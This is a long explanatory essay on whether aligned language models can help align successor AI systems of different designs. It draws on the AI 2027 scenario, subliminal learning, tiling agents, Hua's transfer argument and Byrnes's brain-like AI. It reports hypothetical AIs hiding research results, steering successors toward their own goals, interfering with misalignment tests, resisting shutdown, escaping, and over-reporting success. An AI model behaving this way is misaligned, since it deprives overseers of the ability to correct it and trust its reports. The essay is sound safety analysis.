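### The ending in which OpenBrain goes back a step

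In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain locks the memory that Agent-4's copies share, so they have to message each other in English. It also brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, which gives it five times as much expertise. The researchers take frozen copies of Agent-4 from one week ago, two weeks ago and so on, isolate them, and ask each the same questions about its research. The copies contradict one another. OpenBrain learns that Agent-4 had mostly solved interpretability and was hiding the results. It shuts Agent-4 down and restarts older models.

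The next system, Safer-1, goes back to reasoning in English, and OpenBrain does not train it to make its reasoning look nice. It speeds up AI research by a factor of 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4. It is still misaligned, because its training is much the same, but people can read its plans. OpenBrain tries one training method after another and reads the system's reasoning to see which parts of the Spec it has adopted. This produces Safer-2, which is both readable and aligned.

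OpenBrain then changes the design again, giving Safer-3 a more advanced architecture similar to Agent-4's. Humans can't follow Safer-3's thinking, but Safer-2 can, and helps to align it. Safer-3 then helps to build Safer-4, a superintelligence, in April 2028.

The developer ends up with an opaque design in both endings. In the slower one, it first gets an aligned AI that people can inspect, then uses that AI to manage the move to the opaque design. This ending is about as close as anyone has come to writing a story in which the argument holds.

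The slowdown's success still depends on luck. In the first version of events, Agent-3 finds Agent-4's thinking incomprehensible, so Safer-2 might not understand Safer-3 either. Agent-4's confiscated research would help, but nobody could know in advance that it would be enough. By Safer-4, AIs have written most of the safety tests, and the human researchers disagree about whether the system is aligned. OpenBrain also loses its lead by slowing down. It recovers only because the president makes the trailing American companies sell it most of their computing power, which raises its share of the world total from 20% to 50%.

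### What the authors have said since

Lifland told AXRP that the team spent some time trying to write a good ending for a world where two or three months isn't enough to solve alignment. Everything they wrote seemed unrealistic because it required so much international cooperation. They included the slowdown ending partly to show what success might look like. *AI 2027* warns that this ending is not a recommendation.

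He also said that the team chose what the AIs would want by listing possible goals and picking one, to which he remembered giving a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. When they started, the team's median view was roughly that the AIs would be misaligned. They had numerical models for the speed of AI progress but nothing comparable for alignment, and Lifland described himself as generally confused about how likely alignment was to go well. The scenario is therefore better evidence about how misalignment could spread than about how likely it is.

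Lifland now thinks that several companies will probably be close together, rather than one clearly leading as in *AI 2027*. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a later scenario by Steven Veld from the AI Futures Project, the organisation behind *AI 2027*, has this arrangement. In Veld's story, OpenBrain and a second company adopt neuralese. A third experiments with it, finds that it makes cheating harder to catch, and works on making readable reasoning more efficient instead. A company could therefore refuse to adopt neuralese, although refusing may put it at a disadvantage against its rivals.

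Most of what the AI 2027 team has published since the scenario concerns timing. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and raised this to about 75% in July. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, on figures from the evaluator METR, the speed-up due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all now expect AI that can replace a company's whole human research staff to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown.

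If that is right, the first AI research systems will arrive soon, and little time is left to align them. But it is not evidence about whether they will reason in English or what goals they will have.

The team itself recommends developing AI far more slowly than in either ending. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that their July plan calls for an international deal and a verified slowdown by the United States and China, so that development takes perhaps a decade instead of a year.

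### Power over successors helps whoever has it

The gain from aligning the first AI research systems depends on *s* − *u*, where *s* is the chance that an architecture shift they carry out is safe if they are aligned, and *u* is the chance if they are not. *AI 2027* suggests a way to break this difference into parts.

Let *p* be the chance that the AI researchers manage to give the new system the aims they intend. If they don't manage it, let *b* be the chance that the system turns out safe anyway, through human efforts or luck. Assume that a system successfully built to serve misaligned AIs is never safe. Then

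*s* = *p* + (1 − *p*) × *b*

*u* = (1 − *p*) × *b*

*s* − *u* = *p*

In this simple model, the benefit of aligning the first AI researchers equals their power to shape the next system. The invented values used earlier, *s* = 0.7 and *u* = 0.2, correspond to *p* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.4. Agent-4 has *p* near 1, so a safe outcome is almost impossible if it builds the next system, but would be almost certain if an equally able aligned AI did.

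Now suppose people don't know whether the AIs are aligned, and let *a* be the chance that they are. The total chance of a safe shift is

*a* × *p* + (1 − *p*) × *b*

If *a* is 0.6, raising *p* from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the total from 50% to 58%. If *a* is only 0.3, the same increase in *p* lowers the total from 35% to 31%. Better methods for shaping successors help only when *a* is greater than *b*, meaning the AIs are more likely to be aligned than a successor is to turn out safe without their steering. The kind of interpretability research Agent-4 does would be extremely valuable if people had good reason to trust the AI doing it, but could do more harm than good if they didn't. That is a reason to determine whether the AIs are aligned before they learn to pass on their goals.

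The model leaves out AIs like Agent-3, which are misaligned but have no plan of their own. Agent-3 had roughly good intentions but did a poor job, so its *p* was low and its aims mattered less.

If a scheming AI has a low *p*, its successor might not share its goals either. Lifland thinks this might be the strongest reason for such an AI to try to escape. It could also deliberately slow the research, as Agent-4 does for a while. Either would give people a chance to notice that something was wrong. The most dangerous schemer is one that can already align its successor, because it can be patient and helpful without putting its goals at risk.

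By the same reasoning, if the first AIs in Greenblatt and Stastny's proposal had the wrong goals, each generation would get better at preserving those goals.

### Traits that pass by accident

Agent-4 shapes its successor deliberately, but a trait can also pass between models without anyone planning it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described one way this can happen, which they called *subliminal learning*. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, for instance by telling it that it loved owls, and had it produce data with no apparent connection to the trait, such as continuations of lists of numbers. They then trained a "student", which began as the same model without the trait, on this data.

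The student picked up the trait. It named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time after training on the owl-lover's numbers. Cloud and colleagues also tried a teacher that had become misaligned through earlier training. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but the student still gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of open-ended questions, compared with less than 1% for students of ordinary teachers.

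The effect disappeared when the teacher and the student came from different starting models. A short calculation shows why a common starting point matters. Think of a model's parameters as a long list of numbers, and suppose the teacher differs from the shared starting model by a small change Δ. Let *J* be the table that records how the model's outputs respond to small changes in its parameters. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by roughly *J*Δ. When the student takes a small training step to reduce this difference, its parameters change in proportion to *J*ᵀ*J*Δ, where *J*ᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped. To see whether this step goes towards the teacher, take its product with Δ:

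Δ · (*J*ᵀ*J*Δ) = |*J*Δ|²

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the data is about, and usually moves towards it. Cloud and colleagues proved a more general version of this result. The argument requires the student and teacher to have the same *J* and the same list of parameters. If the student has a different architecture, its parameters don't correspond to the teacher's, so "towards the teacher" has no meaning.

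Later work has found the effect in more models but suggests it is less general than it first appeared. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) notes that researchers have seen it in several OpenAI models and in small open models from Alibaba and Google. The paper attributes the effect to LoRA, an efficient method that leaves a model's original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. OpenAI doesn't publish how its retraining service works, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the results on its models have the same cause. If this explanation holds generally, a developer who trained a whole new system in the ordinary way would face less risk from this effect, even without an architecture shift.

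Hidden signals in data are probably a minor worry, then, for a successor with a really new architecture. But Agent-5 counts as a new paradigm even though Agent-4 makes it by untangling and rewriting its own circuits. A developer who built a new system out of large pieces of an old model might also carry over unwanted parts along with the useful ones.

Good habits would stop passing by accident too. A new system wouldn't become honest just because an honest model had produced its training data, unless the data itself taught honesty. The old AIs would have to instil alignment afresh, through channels that work for any design:

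- *Training data.* The old AI writes examples and decides which to keep. If its own answers flatter people, a new system that imitates them will learn to flatter, whatever its architecture.
- *Reward design.* The old AI marks the new one's work, so the new one learns whatever satisfies the marker, including its blind spots. Copies of Agent-3 and Agent-4 help to grade Agent-4 in this way.
- *Written specifications.* The old AI may draft the rules or decide what a vague rule means. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain adds a rule that AIs must not help with unapproved attempts to change the goals of future AIs.
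- *Tests.* The old AI may write or run the tests that a new system has to pass. In the same ending, China runs American tests for misalignment on its own AI, using older models, and the AI passes. The Americans suspect that it has interfered, since it has been running security at the data centres.

People can at least read examples, rules and tests, whereas nobody would find a love of owls by reading a list of numbers. The channels that remain after an architecture shift would therefore tend to be the ones that humans have some hope of checking, though they would need enough time and the ability to recognise a subtly bad test.

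### Could an AI prove that its successor is safe?

A mathematical proof would be better than any test, and there is a body of research on the idea. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which approve further ones, so that the design and its goals repeat like tiles on a floor. They found that the most obvious way to set this up runs into a limit on what a logical system can prove about itself.

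The problem arises like this:

1. An agent takes an action only if it can prove from its axioms that the action is safe.
2. It considers building a successor that has the same axioms and follows the same rule.
3. It can't go through all the successor's future actions in advance. It needs a general guarantee that whatever the successor proves to be safe really is safe.
4. Since the two share their axioms, the agent has to prove that anything provable from its own axioms is true.

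A theorem by the logician Martin Löb rules this out. If *T* is a set of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, and *T* proves "if *T* proves *P*, then *P* is true", then *T* already proves *P*. An agent that could prove the general guarantee could therefore prove every statement, including false ones, which would make its proofs worthless. *Tiling Agents*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, calls an agent's resulting inability to trust its successors the *Löbian obstacle*.

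The agent can still trust a successor with weaker axioms than its own. But that successor could trust only one with still weaker axioms, and so on, which is the opposite of what we want from self-improving AIs. A version of Löb's theorem also applies to reasoners with limited time and memory, so real machines still face this obstacle.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around it, but regarded the underlying puzzle as only partly solved. That same year, Stuart Armstrong pointed out that it does not affect agents that reason with probabilities, though he gave no positive result for them. Such an agent can be 99% sure that its successor's reasoning is sound, which is enough for many decisions. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches the first basic positive results for agents of this kind. It looks for conditions under which agents keep their properties over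 time if they choose whatever has the best expected outcome, weighing each possible result by its probability. It concentrates on versions of *updateless* decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it learned the details of its situation. Such an agent has less reason to rewrite itself later, since it has already decided what it should do in each case.

Language models are unlikely to demand a proof before they train a successor, so the Löbian obstacle probably won't stop an architecture shift in practice. But it means that even an ideal reasoner would have to accept some risk in trusting a successor that reasons as powerfully as it does. A familiar architecture would not remove the obstacle, which comes from the strength of the successor's reasoning.

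A better theory of tiling would also apply regardless of an agent's goals. If it explained how an agent could preserve its goals through a complete redesign, Agent-4 could use it just as well as Safer-2 could.

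## When language models help build a system that is not a language model

In the AI 2027 scenario, the AI that designs a new kind of system is already scheming. In early 2026, Tim Hua, a former economist training as an alignment researcher, considered a similar change of design without assuming that the AI designer was scheming. He was planning to work on aligning language models, and wanted to know whether that work would still reduce the risk of an AI takeover if, as many people believe, the first AI capable of one is quite different from today's language models.

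According to a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, work on aligning language models would help align a system that is not a language model in two ways. In *direct transfer*, researchers apply what they developed for language models to the new system. In *indirect transfer*, language models help train and oversee the new system, and they do this better because people have aligned them.

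### What would count as a different system

Hua counts an AI as a language model if developers train it roughly as they train today's models. The pre-training data need not all be text, but the training must use stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters in many small steps. The post lists some alternatives, starting with the ones most like today's models:

- an AI that keeps learning while people use it, and gains most of its abilities by updating a memory instead of its parameters
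- a hybrid that gets much of its ability from a symbolic program
- an AI that learns to pursue goals, perhaps through reinforcement learning, before it has a comprehensive picture of the world
- a group of AIs far more powerful than any of its members, as a human society is far more powerful than one person
- a system that other AIs build with great care; to teach it law, for example, a language model might adjust its parameters and modules directly instead of training it on law textbooks

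Automated research could make the last of these practical. Today's training methods use a lot of computing power and little skilled labour for each thing a model learns, which makes sense while skilled researchers are scarce. If AIs supply millions of hours of skilled labour, building parts of a system by hand might become worthwhile. Agent-5 is roughly this kind of system, since Agent-4 rewrites much of it as program code.

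Defining a language model by how it was trained doesn't always capture the differences that matter for safety. Agent-3's reasoning takes the form of lists of numbers that nobody can read, but it would probably still count as a language model. Safety methods that depend on reading a model's reasoning could therefore stop working before any architecture shift.

Hua assumes that the new system is at least as powerful as current language models but not wildly superhuman, and that developers can train it to do specific things. If it isn't too far ahead, language models may still be useful as overseers. If developers can train it, researchers can train a known fault into a copy and see whether their methods find it. Hua sets aside the later move to wildly superhuman AI, treating it as another shift that raises similar problems. The post therefore argues for the weak conclusion that aligning language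 models makes the shift less dangerous.

### What the language models would have to do well

If language models do much of the work of building their successors, they will influence whether those successors are aligned. Scheming models might sabotage the safety research, or steer the new system towards their own goals as Agent-4 does. Hua doesn't think a developer who had to rely on such models would necessarily be doomed. There are ways to get useful work out of untrusted AIs when no single action can do much damage, and a developer might offer a scheming AI something it wants in return for honest work. But the situation would be much better if the models were aligned.

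Even models that aren't scheming could do the job badly. Hua adds that they must try their best at work that is hard to check and must not be overconfident in claiming to have aligned a successor.

A made-up example shows how much the second requirement matters. Suppose language models try to align a new system and succeed 40% of the time. When they succeed, they always report success. If they also report success after 80% of their failures, the chance that a system with a favourable report really is aligned is

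0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.8) ≈ 45%

If the models report success after only 10% of their failures, the chance rises to 87%. They are no better at alignment, but the developer usually finds out when to stop. The chance would be about 70% at GPT-5.5's 29% rate of false reports on impossible coding tasks. That rate could well be higher for alignment research, since a program can't check most of it.

This gives researchers the fairly specific goal of training language models that do careful safety research and admit when it has failed. Such models would be useful for any of the alternatives on the list.

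Trusted language models could also examine the new system's actions and block dangerous ones. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes an arrangement in which a monitor that uses few resources checks everything and passes only the most suspicious cases to a slower review that uses more. The system under review doesn't have to be a language model. A commenter on Hua's post made the same point about research on controlling untrusted AIs, much of which assumes only that the AI is a program running on a computer. The monitors still have to be able to recognise dangerous actions.

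### The tools they could bring

Behavioural tests are the easiest tools to reuse. Hua expects that researchers could run existing tests for dangerous abilities and scheming unchanged on a new system. The same goes for automated auditors such as Petri, which Anthropic's researchers used to check their agents' work.

Researchers could also repeat many of their existing experiments on the new system. In one well-known kind, a team trains a model to have a hidden objective and challenges other teams to find it. In another, researchers give a model tasks on which it can cheat and see whether it starts to misbehave in other ways. The results might be different for the new system, but the questions would still be worth asking, and Hua suggests that language models could do most of the work of rerunning the experiments.

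Methods for reading a system's internal activity are less certain to work. In one common method, researchers break the activity into many components, only a few of which are active at any moment, and interpret each one by looking at the situations that activate it. Hua expects this to carry over reasonably well, because any general AI needs only a small part of its knowledge for a given task. Different AIs that learn about the same world may also represent it in similar ways. If they do, a language model might be able to translate a new system's internal states into English. Researchers have already translated between different models' representations of text without using matched examples.

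If the new system doesn't reason in text, that could be a serious loss for safety. A reader of another essay on language models and alignment pointed out that many near-term safety plans treat written reasoning as their main evidence about what a model is doing. A second reader, who studies networks that carry an internal state from step to step instead, replied that these networks are often easier to interpret than language models.

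A more general worry is that the new system might *generalise* differently, applying what it learned in training to new situations in a different way from language models. Hua gives the example of a personality test that reliably detects flattery in language models but predicts nothing about the new system. The faults that researchers deliberately train into the new system may also differ from those that arise on their own. Similar internal representations would only partly help, because two systems could have the same concept of honesty while only one was honest.

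A large advantage of direct transfer is that it doesn't depend on who builds the new system. Good tools can raise *r*, the chance that the shift goes safely if someone other than the first AI researchers carries it out. If there is a 50% chance that someone else does, raising *r* from 0.4 to 0.45 adds 2.5 percentage points to the overall chance of a safe shift, whether or not the first AI researchers are aligned. In the earlier example, making the first AI researchers ten percentage points more likely to be aligned had the same benefit. But the gain from better tools depends on rivals choosing to use them.

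### An agent that learns to act before it understands people

The third system on the list learns to pursue goals before it knows much about the world, so it would have goals before anyone could discuss them with it. *The LLM Paradigm Is Well-Suited For Alignment* points out that language models, by contrast, understand language and human values before they become strong agents, so developers can talk to them and ask for their help during alignment.

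Suppose a developer trains such an agent in simulated warehouses and rewards it for each parcel it delivers. If switching it off ends the reward, the agent will tend to learn to avoid being switched off long before it learns that people exist. Once it learns about people, it may carry over this habit and resist their attempts to switch it off.

An aligned language model could help a great deal at this stage. It could notice the problem in advance and design the simulation so that the agent lost no reward when it was shut down. It could also create thousands of varied warehouses and search for ways to earn the reward without delivering parcels. AI agents did similar work well in the 2026 experiments, but here too the model might not look for a fault that nobody had described. It also could not simply ask the agent what it had learned.

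The language model could also work out safety rules from the agent's accidents. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) tested language-model agents in simple grid worlds with hidden safety rules. The only safety feedback was whether something dangerous had happened. Within 5 to 15 attempts, the agents inferred what to avoid and wrote it down in plain language, which a person could read and correct. The method failed when the agents received only the ordinary reward.

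Pre-training helped the agents learn quickly by teaching them what kinds of things tend to be dangerous. The warehouse agent would lack that knowledge, so a language model would have to watch the agent, infer the rule and build it into the agent's reward. That seems feasible in a warehouse, but the grid-world results are weak evidence about environments that are unfamiliar to the language model too.

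Next, the agent has to learn about the wider world. A language model could supply this knowledge by predicting the consequences of each action before the agent takes it. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) examines this approach for agents that are themselves language models. The predictions could be unreliable, and even reliable ones did not always lead to safer decisions. The paper also describes earlier work by Qian and colleagues, who found that agents either rarely asked for such predictions or misread them, and that forcing agents to use them brought no consistent improvement.

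The warehouse agent could be harder to help, since it might understand a prediction perfectly and not care. Teaching it about people could even be dangerous, because if it already wants to avoid shutdown, understanding its operators better would help it do so. The language model would therefore need to find out what the agent was trying to achieve before teaching it much about people, when the agent couldn't yet explain itself. Translating the agent's internal states would be especially valuable at that stage, but might also be least reliable, because the agent would share few concepts with a language model.

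Once the agent knew enough to be useful, the language model could run behavioural tests and monitor the agent's work, though both would be harder than usual. Google DeepMind notes that developers can give feedback only on the kinds of action that come up in training, and the warehouse agent would be acting in situations very different from warehouse work. It would also have spent most of its existence finding ways to score well, and it might do the same on a safety test.

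The language model would eventually have to decide whether this evidence was good enough. An aligned model with sound judgement might well conclude that it wasn't, and recommend teaching the next agent about people before training it to pursue goals. That advice could be more useful than the model's help at any earlier stage, if the developer was willing to give up whatever had made the new design attractive.

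### Whether better assistants bring the shift forward

More aligned language models may also be better at inventing their replacements. Hua accepts this but thinks it is mostly the familiar worry that alignment research makes AI more capable. The worry is more serious if language models are much safer than what follows them, because anything that speeds up the shift would then shorten the safer period.

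The essay *when capabilities work is the safe bet* argues that if language models are unusually easy to align, it may be better to make them more capable than to make them safer, so that one of them becomes the first superintelligence.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the first superintelligence is equally likely to be a language model or something else, and the chance of catastrophe is 20% with a language model and 80% otherwise. The overall risk is then 50%. Safety research that cuts the 20% by a tenth, to 18%, lowers the overall risk from 50% to 49%. Capabilities research that instead raises the chance that a language model comes first by a tenth, to 55%, lowers the overall risk from 50% to 47%.

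But this calculation leaves out indirect transfer. If the safety research also made language models better at aligning other systems, reducing the 80% to 76%, it too would lower the overall risk to 47%. The capabilities research might also help less than it seems to. More capable language models would speed up the search for their own replacements, so they might not become any more likely to reach superintelligence first.

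### A shift by way of hybrids

The shift may have no clear beginning. One commenter on Hua's post expected a period of hybrid systems, in which language models are important components of other AIs or advise them. Current designs make hybrids fairly easy to build. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, each layer adds its result to a running list of numbers that all later layers can use. A developer can therefore insert a new kind of layer without redesigning the rest, and might later start removing the old ones.

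A gradual shift would make indirect transfer easier. The language model and human researchers could study each new part while the rest of the system was still familiar and could answer questions in English. But the familiar part could falsely reassure them by producing sensible explanations for decisions that the new part was making. Researchers could test for this by altering one part at a time and checking whether the decisions and the explanations changed together.

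Even a radically new design might arrive gradually. Its first versions would probably be inefficient, and developers might combine them with language models to make them useful. Language models would then have weak versions to practise on. Byrnes doesn't expect the new design to arrive this gradually. He argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that very little research may separate its first working version from superintelligence. If so, nobody would use it, even inside the company that built it, before it could take over.

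## Brain-like AI: Byrnes's case that language models will not be the ones to make the next design safe

If brain-like AI arrives as suddenly as Byrnes expects, language models will have little time to study it. He thinks people will probably discover it, using language models as tools. In the earlier formula, this means a low *q*, the chance that the first AI research systems carry out the architecture shift. He also doubts that the shift would go much better if they did carry it out, which means a low *s*.

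### An algorithm nobody has found yet

Byrnes starts by observing that a group of people can start a company and build it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without anyone smarter assigning tasks and keeping the project on track. When he wrote *Foom & Doom 1* in June 2025, AIs were nowhere near able to do this. He expects that language models never will be, however developers train them.

Byrnes infers that language models lack a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that the brain has. His main evidence is the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which he regards as a fairly uniform learning algorithm that starts from a random state. The cortex has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers. The algorithm can't be enormously complicated, because the instructions for building a brain have to fit in the small human genome. People had the same brain design long before anyone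 farmed or built a rocket, yet they worked out how to do both. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories about what the layers do, but nobody has turned one into a program that can do what the cortex does.

Byrnes argues that such a powerful algorithm could exist without anyone having found it, even with so much money at stake, because simple ideas can be hard to find. People took a surprisingly long time to put wheels on suitcases. His other example is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. It was still unproved in 2025 despite a million-dollar prize, and he saw no reason to assume that a proof must be very complicated.

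The brain shows that some algorithm can do what people do, but it is weaker evidence that this algorithm is very different from the ones developers already have. Some of Byrnes's readers think the cortex works roughly like a language model, building a model of the world by predicting things, and that what AI lacks is in other parts of the brain. Another reader pointed out that several alternatives to the transformer perform about as well but not clearly better, which suggests that most of the gains come from scale. Someone else replied that all these designs may share the same limitation.

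### Little computing power and little further research

Byrnes guesses that one consumer graphics card would be enough to train a brain-like AI to human level from scratch. Training would then take less than a thousandth of the computing power that developers were using to train language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ basic operations to train, and a thousandth of that is about 2 × 10²². If he is right, far more groups could afford to build a brain-like AI.

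Byrnes also thinks that once the new design does anything impressive, getting it to superintelligence would take only 0 to 30 person-years of further research. He reads *AI 2027* as allowing millions of person-years for the same progress. He expects this step to take at most two years and doesn't rule out that it could happen within a single training run.

Byrnes's reason is that a brain-like AI wouldn't learn by imitation. A language model becomes useful quickly because it copies what people know, but he thinks human knowledge then limits how far it can go. A brain-like AI would have to work things out for itself, like AlphaZero, a program that learned Go and chess by playing against itself. It takes a lot of work to get such a program to the level of a skilled human, but little more to get it far beyond any human. Byrnes also says that children who grow up without a grammatical language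 invent one, as deaf children did in Nicaragua, but that a language model never trained on grammatical text wouldn't.

If Byrnes is right about the pace, nobody could rely on early versions of the new AI to help with alignment. He thinks that by the time they were good enough to help, they could also invent superintelligence with a bit more trial and error, while alignment would still need difficult conceptual work. Any AI help would have to come from language models, and it would have to start before the new design looked important.

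In a long reply to the essay, one critic disputes the sudden jump. The critic argues that before anyone has an efficient version of the algorithm, someone will have a clumsy one that needs perhaps 1,000 times as much computing power as a brain, and that AI companies already own data centres that could run it. The critic expects such a system to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Developers might also speed up its early progress by training it to imitate people, even though the brain doesn't learn that way. The critic also cites AlphaZero against Byrnes, estimating that it took 30 to 300 times as much computing power to reach a strongly superhuman level as to reach the level of a skilled human.

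Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) also argues that a new paradigm won't bring a sudden leap. AI companies have little reason to risk a new paradigm while the old one keeps improving. When it stops improving, they will try the alternatives they already know about until one works, and progress will continue from where language models left off.

Byrnes says he won't defend his figure for computing power in the essay. The critic's account fits the history of AI better. As the critic notes, the core of a modern language model is simple enough to explain in 30 pages, yet it took many years of research to get this far. But the critic's account leaves only a year or so to align the new kind of system, which isn't long if nobody has prepared.

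### What language models gain from imitating people

Byrnes doesn't think today's language models are secretly ruthless. In *Foom & Doom 2*, also from June 2025, he attributes this to where their abilities come from. When a language model does something clever, it is usually because a person would have written something similar. The model outputs the words it predicts a person would write, and it picks up people's ordinary decency the same way it picks up their knowledge.

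He illustrates this with partly invented numbers for the chance that a model produces a correct proof of some difficult theorem:

| Stage | Chance of a correct proof |
| --- | --- |
| Before any training | 10⁻⁵⁰ |
| After pre-training | 0.1% |
| After training on human or AI feedback | 1% |
| After reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers | 30% |

Pre-training doubles the chance about 156 times and everything after it only about eight times, so by this measure pre-training supplies 95% of the improvement. But the measure gives little weight to the last eight doublings, which turn a useless model into a useful one. It also doesn't distinguish between facts and goals, and a fairly small change to a model could make a large difference to what it tries to do.

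A brain-like AI wouldn't get its behaviour by copying. Byrnes imagines someone watching a man, Ahmed, queue for ice cream. An observer with no social instincts learns that people who stand in the queue get ice cream, and will join only to get some. Most people also feel some urge to fit in, or feel sorry for Ahmed if he looks sad, because innate drives make them care about such things. A brain-like AI would lack these drives unless its developers supplied them.

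Language models would have to make the next design safe through its *reward function*, the code that calculates how well the AI is doing. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026), Byrnes argues that a powerful learner will pursue a high score by any available means. For example, it may drug someone if the code rewards it for making that person happy, or learn to lie without getting caught if the code penalises lying.

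Byrnes says nobody knows how to write a reward function that avoids this, but he thinks it is possible because evolution did it. He believes the genome builds compassion into people with the equivalent of dozens to hundreds of lines of code, and in much of his research he tries to work out what those lines are.

### Why he doesn't count on language models

The obvious reply to all this is premise 2: language-model agents will discover the brain-like algorithm themselves.

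Byrnes disagrees with the prediction. He expects language models to speed up human researchers' work, as Google and PyTorch (a popular library of machine-learning code) already do, while people still come up with the ideas.

Byrnes also thinks it would matter little if the prediction came true. Even if language models discovered the algorithm entirely by themselves, the world would still contain a powerful new kind of AI that nobody knew how to align. In *Foom & Doom 2* he allows one exception, where the models are much wiser than people and better at cooperating and coordinating, but he doesn't particularly expect this. His argument challenges the claim in premise 3 that aligned AIs would recognise a danger and hold back.

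One critic objected that anyone who used capable and fairly harmless language models to invent dangerous agents could also use them to make those agents safe. This is the indirect transfer that Hua describes. Byrnes answered that very capable humans could already be doing that safety work, but the overwhelming majority aren't interested. He guessed that perhaps 1,000 times as much money and effort goes into making reinforcement-learning agents more powerful as into making them safe, and he saw no reason for this to change when language models do the research.

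Who decides what to work on matters, as a simple example shows. Suppose that at the current pace the new design is 25 years away, and making it safe would take 500 years. Language models then speed up both kinds of research by a factor of 100. The design arrives in three months, by which time people and AIs have done 25 years' worth of safety work, or 5% of what is needed. Without the language models, people would have done the same 5% before the design arrived, but over 25 years.

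Language models that only followed instructions would therefore make little difference. They would need to shift effort toward safety, for instance by persuading a company to put more of its researchers on it, or by making safety research easier to automate than research on making AI more powerful. Byrnes is open to such a shift, which puts him close to the weak conclusion. He has said he would welcome ideas for making the near-future world, full of language models, wiser than today's world, since someone will invent superintelligence in it.

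Byrnes is less hopeful about using language models as overseers. Suppose a brain-like AI has spent six months working out a strategy for a new company. Each of its decisions depends on what it learned in those months, so a weaker AI can't judge a sample of them without learning most of it too. Byrnes adds that this learning could change the overseer's motivations. Greenblatt replied under the essay that training on human feedback, interpretability and methods for controlling untrusted AIs would all carry over to brain-like AI fairly straightforwardly. The company example is a real difficulty for tests of individual decisions, but it matters less for a monitor that only has to notice the AI trying to copy itself onto outside computers.

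### Which would come first?

Some readers disagree with Byrnes, arguing that language models are the main reason to expect very powerful AI soon. If these models stall before reaching the level of human researchers, these readers see little reason to expect a brain-like algorithm within the next ten years. If the models do reach that level, the readers expect them to be available when the new design arrives.

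However, people could find the algorithm soon without much help from AI. One commenter estimated that a training run with as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime cost about $200,000 in 2025 and would cost about $30,000 in 2030. If researchers will find the missing idea once they can afford plenty of experiments at that scale, they may be close to it.

Astral Codex Ten reaches a similar conclusion with a rule of thumb called Lindy's law, according to which things that have lasted a long time tend to last a long time more. If the latest big advance is *a* years old, the rule puts the chance of waiting at least *t* more years for the next one at

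*a* ÷ (*a* + *t*)

The transformer was nine years old in 2026, which would give a one-in-four chance of something equally important within three years. Deep learning, the broader approach behind it, was 16 years old, which would give a one-in-four chance of something equally fundamental within about five years. These estimates are very rough, but they count against treating a new paradigm as a reason to relax. Byrnes said in 2025 that the new design was probably 5 to 25 years away.

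If Lifland, Halstead and colleagues are right about 2027, language models will probably get there first, though perhaps only by a few years.

Another of Byrnes's readers imagines language models that build their own successors without ever becoming superintelligent. If these models took many years to invent superintelligence, they might also come up with the concepts needed to align it. But the reader thinks they might instead invent it quickly, before they were wise enough to make it safe. The outcome then depends on whether AIs are better at inventing superintelligence or at working out how to align it, and a good deal of evidence about that appeared in 2026.

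### The "research tool" answer and the evidence from 2026

Some of this evidence concerns speed. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic report for relying on a survey about the use of its models, partly because it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR also thought the report overlooked the chance that AI would greatly speed up research before automating all of it. In its November report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR had access to internal data and estimated that the pace at Anthropic had doubled relative to March 2024 to October 2025, with around 80% of the acceleration due to AI. The estimate covers well-specified tasks.

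If the old pace is 1 and the new pace is 2, AI added 0.8, which is 40% of Anthropic's progress at the new pace. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The estimate also doesn't settle the argument with Byrnes, since a good enough tool could double the pace of research while people still had all the ideas.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests more directly whether AIs can decide what to try. It gave language models eight problems in AI research, such as choosing data for pre-training or modelling human preferences. The model under test designed experiments and interpreted the results but wrote no code. A separate AI, Claude Opus 4.8, ran the experiments. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computation on a single data-centre chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions with the same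 AI assistant, and the best human attempt at each problem served as the standard.

They then compared how much computation each needed:

compute multiplier = computing time the expert needed ÷ computing time the model needed

Both times are for reaching the same score. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, at 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. For the best models, the multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of the final results relative to the experts' improved more slowly, doubling about every 15 months with no sign of acceleration.

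This suggests that language models aren't tools like a search engine, because a search engine doesn't choose the next experiment. But TasteVal leaves out the step that matters most for a new paradigm, deciding what problem to work on. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI sort 540 of the models' submissions by novelty. Some used a known method with different settings, others combined known methods, and a few changed a method's structure. None introduced a component that was missing from the literature. About 1,600 more experiments from the best runs contained no inventions either.

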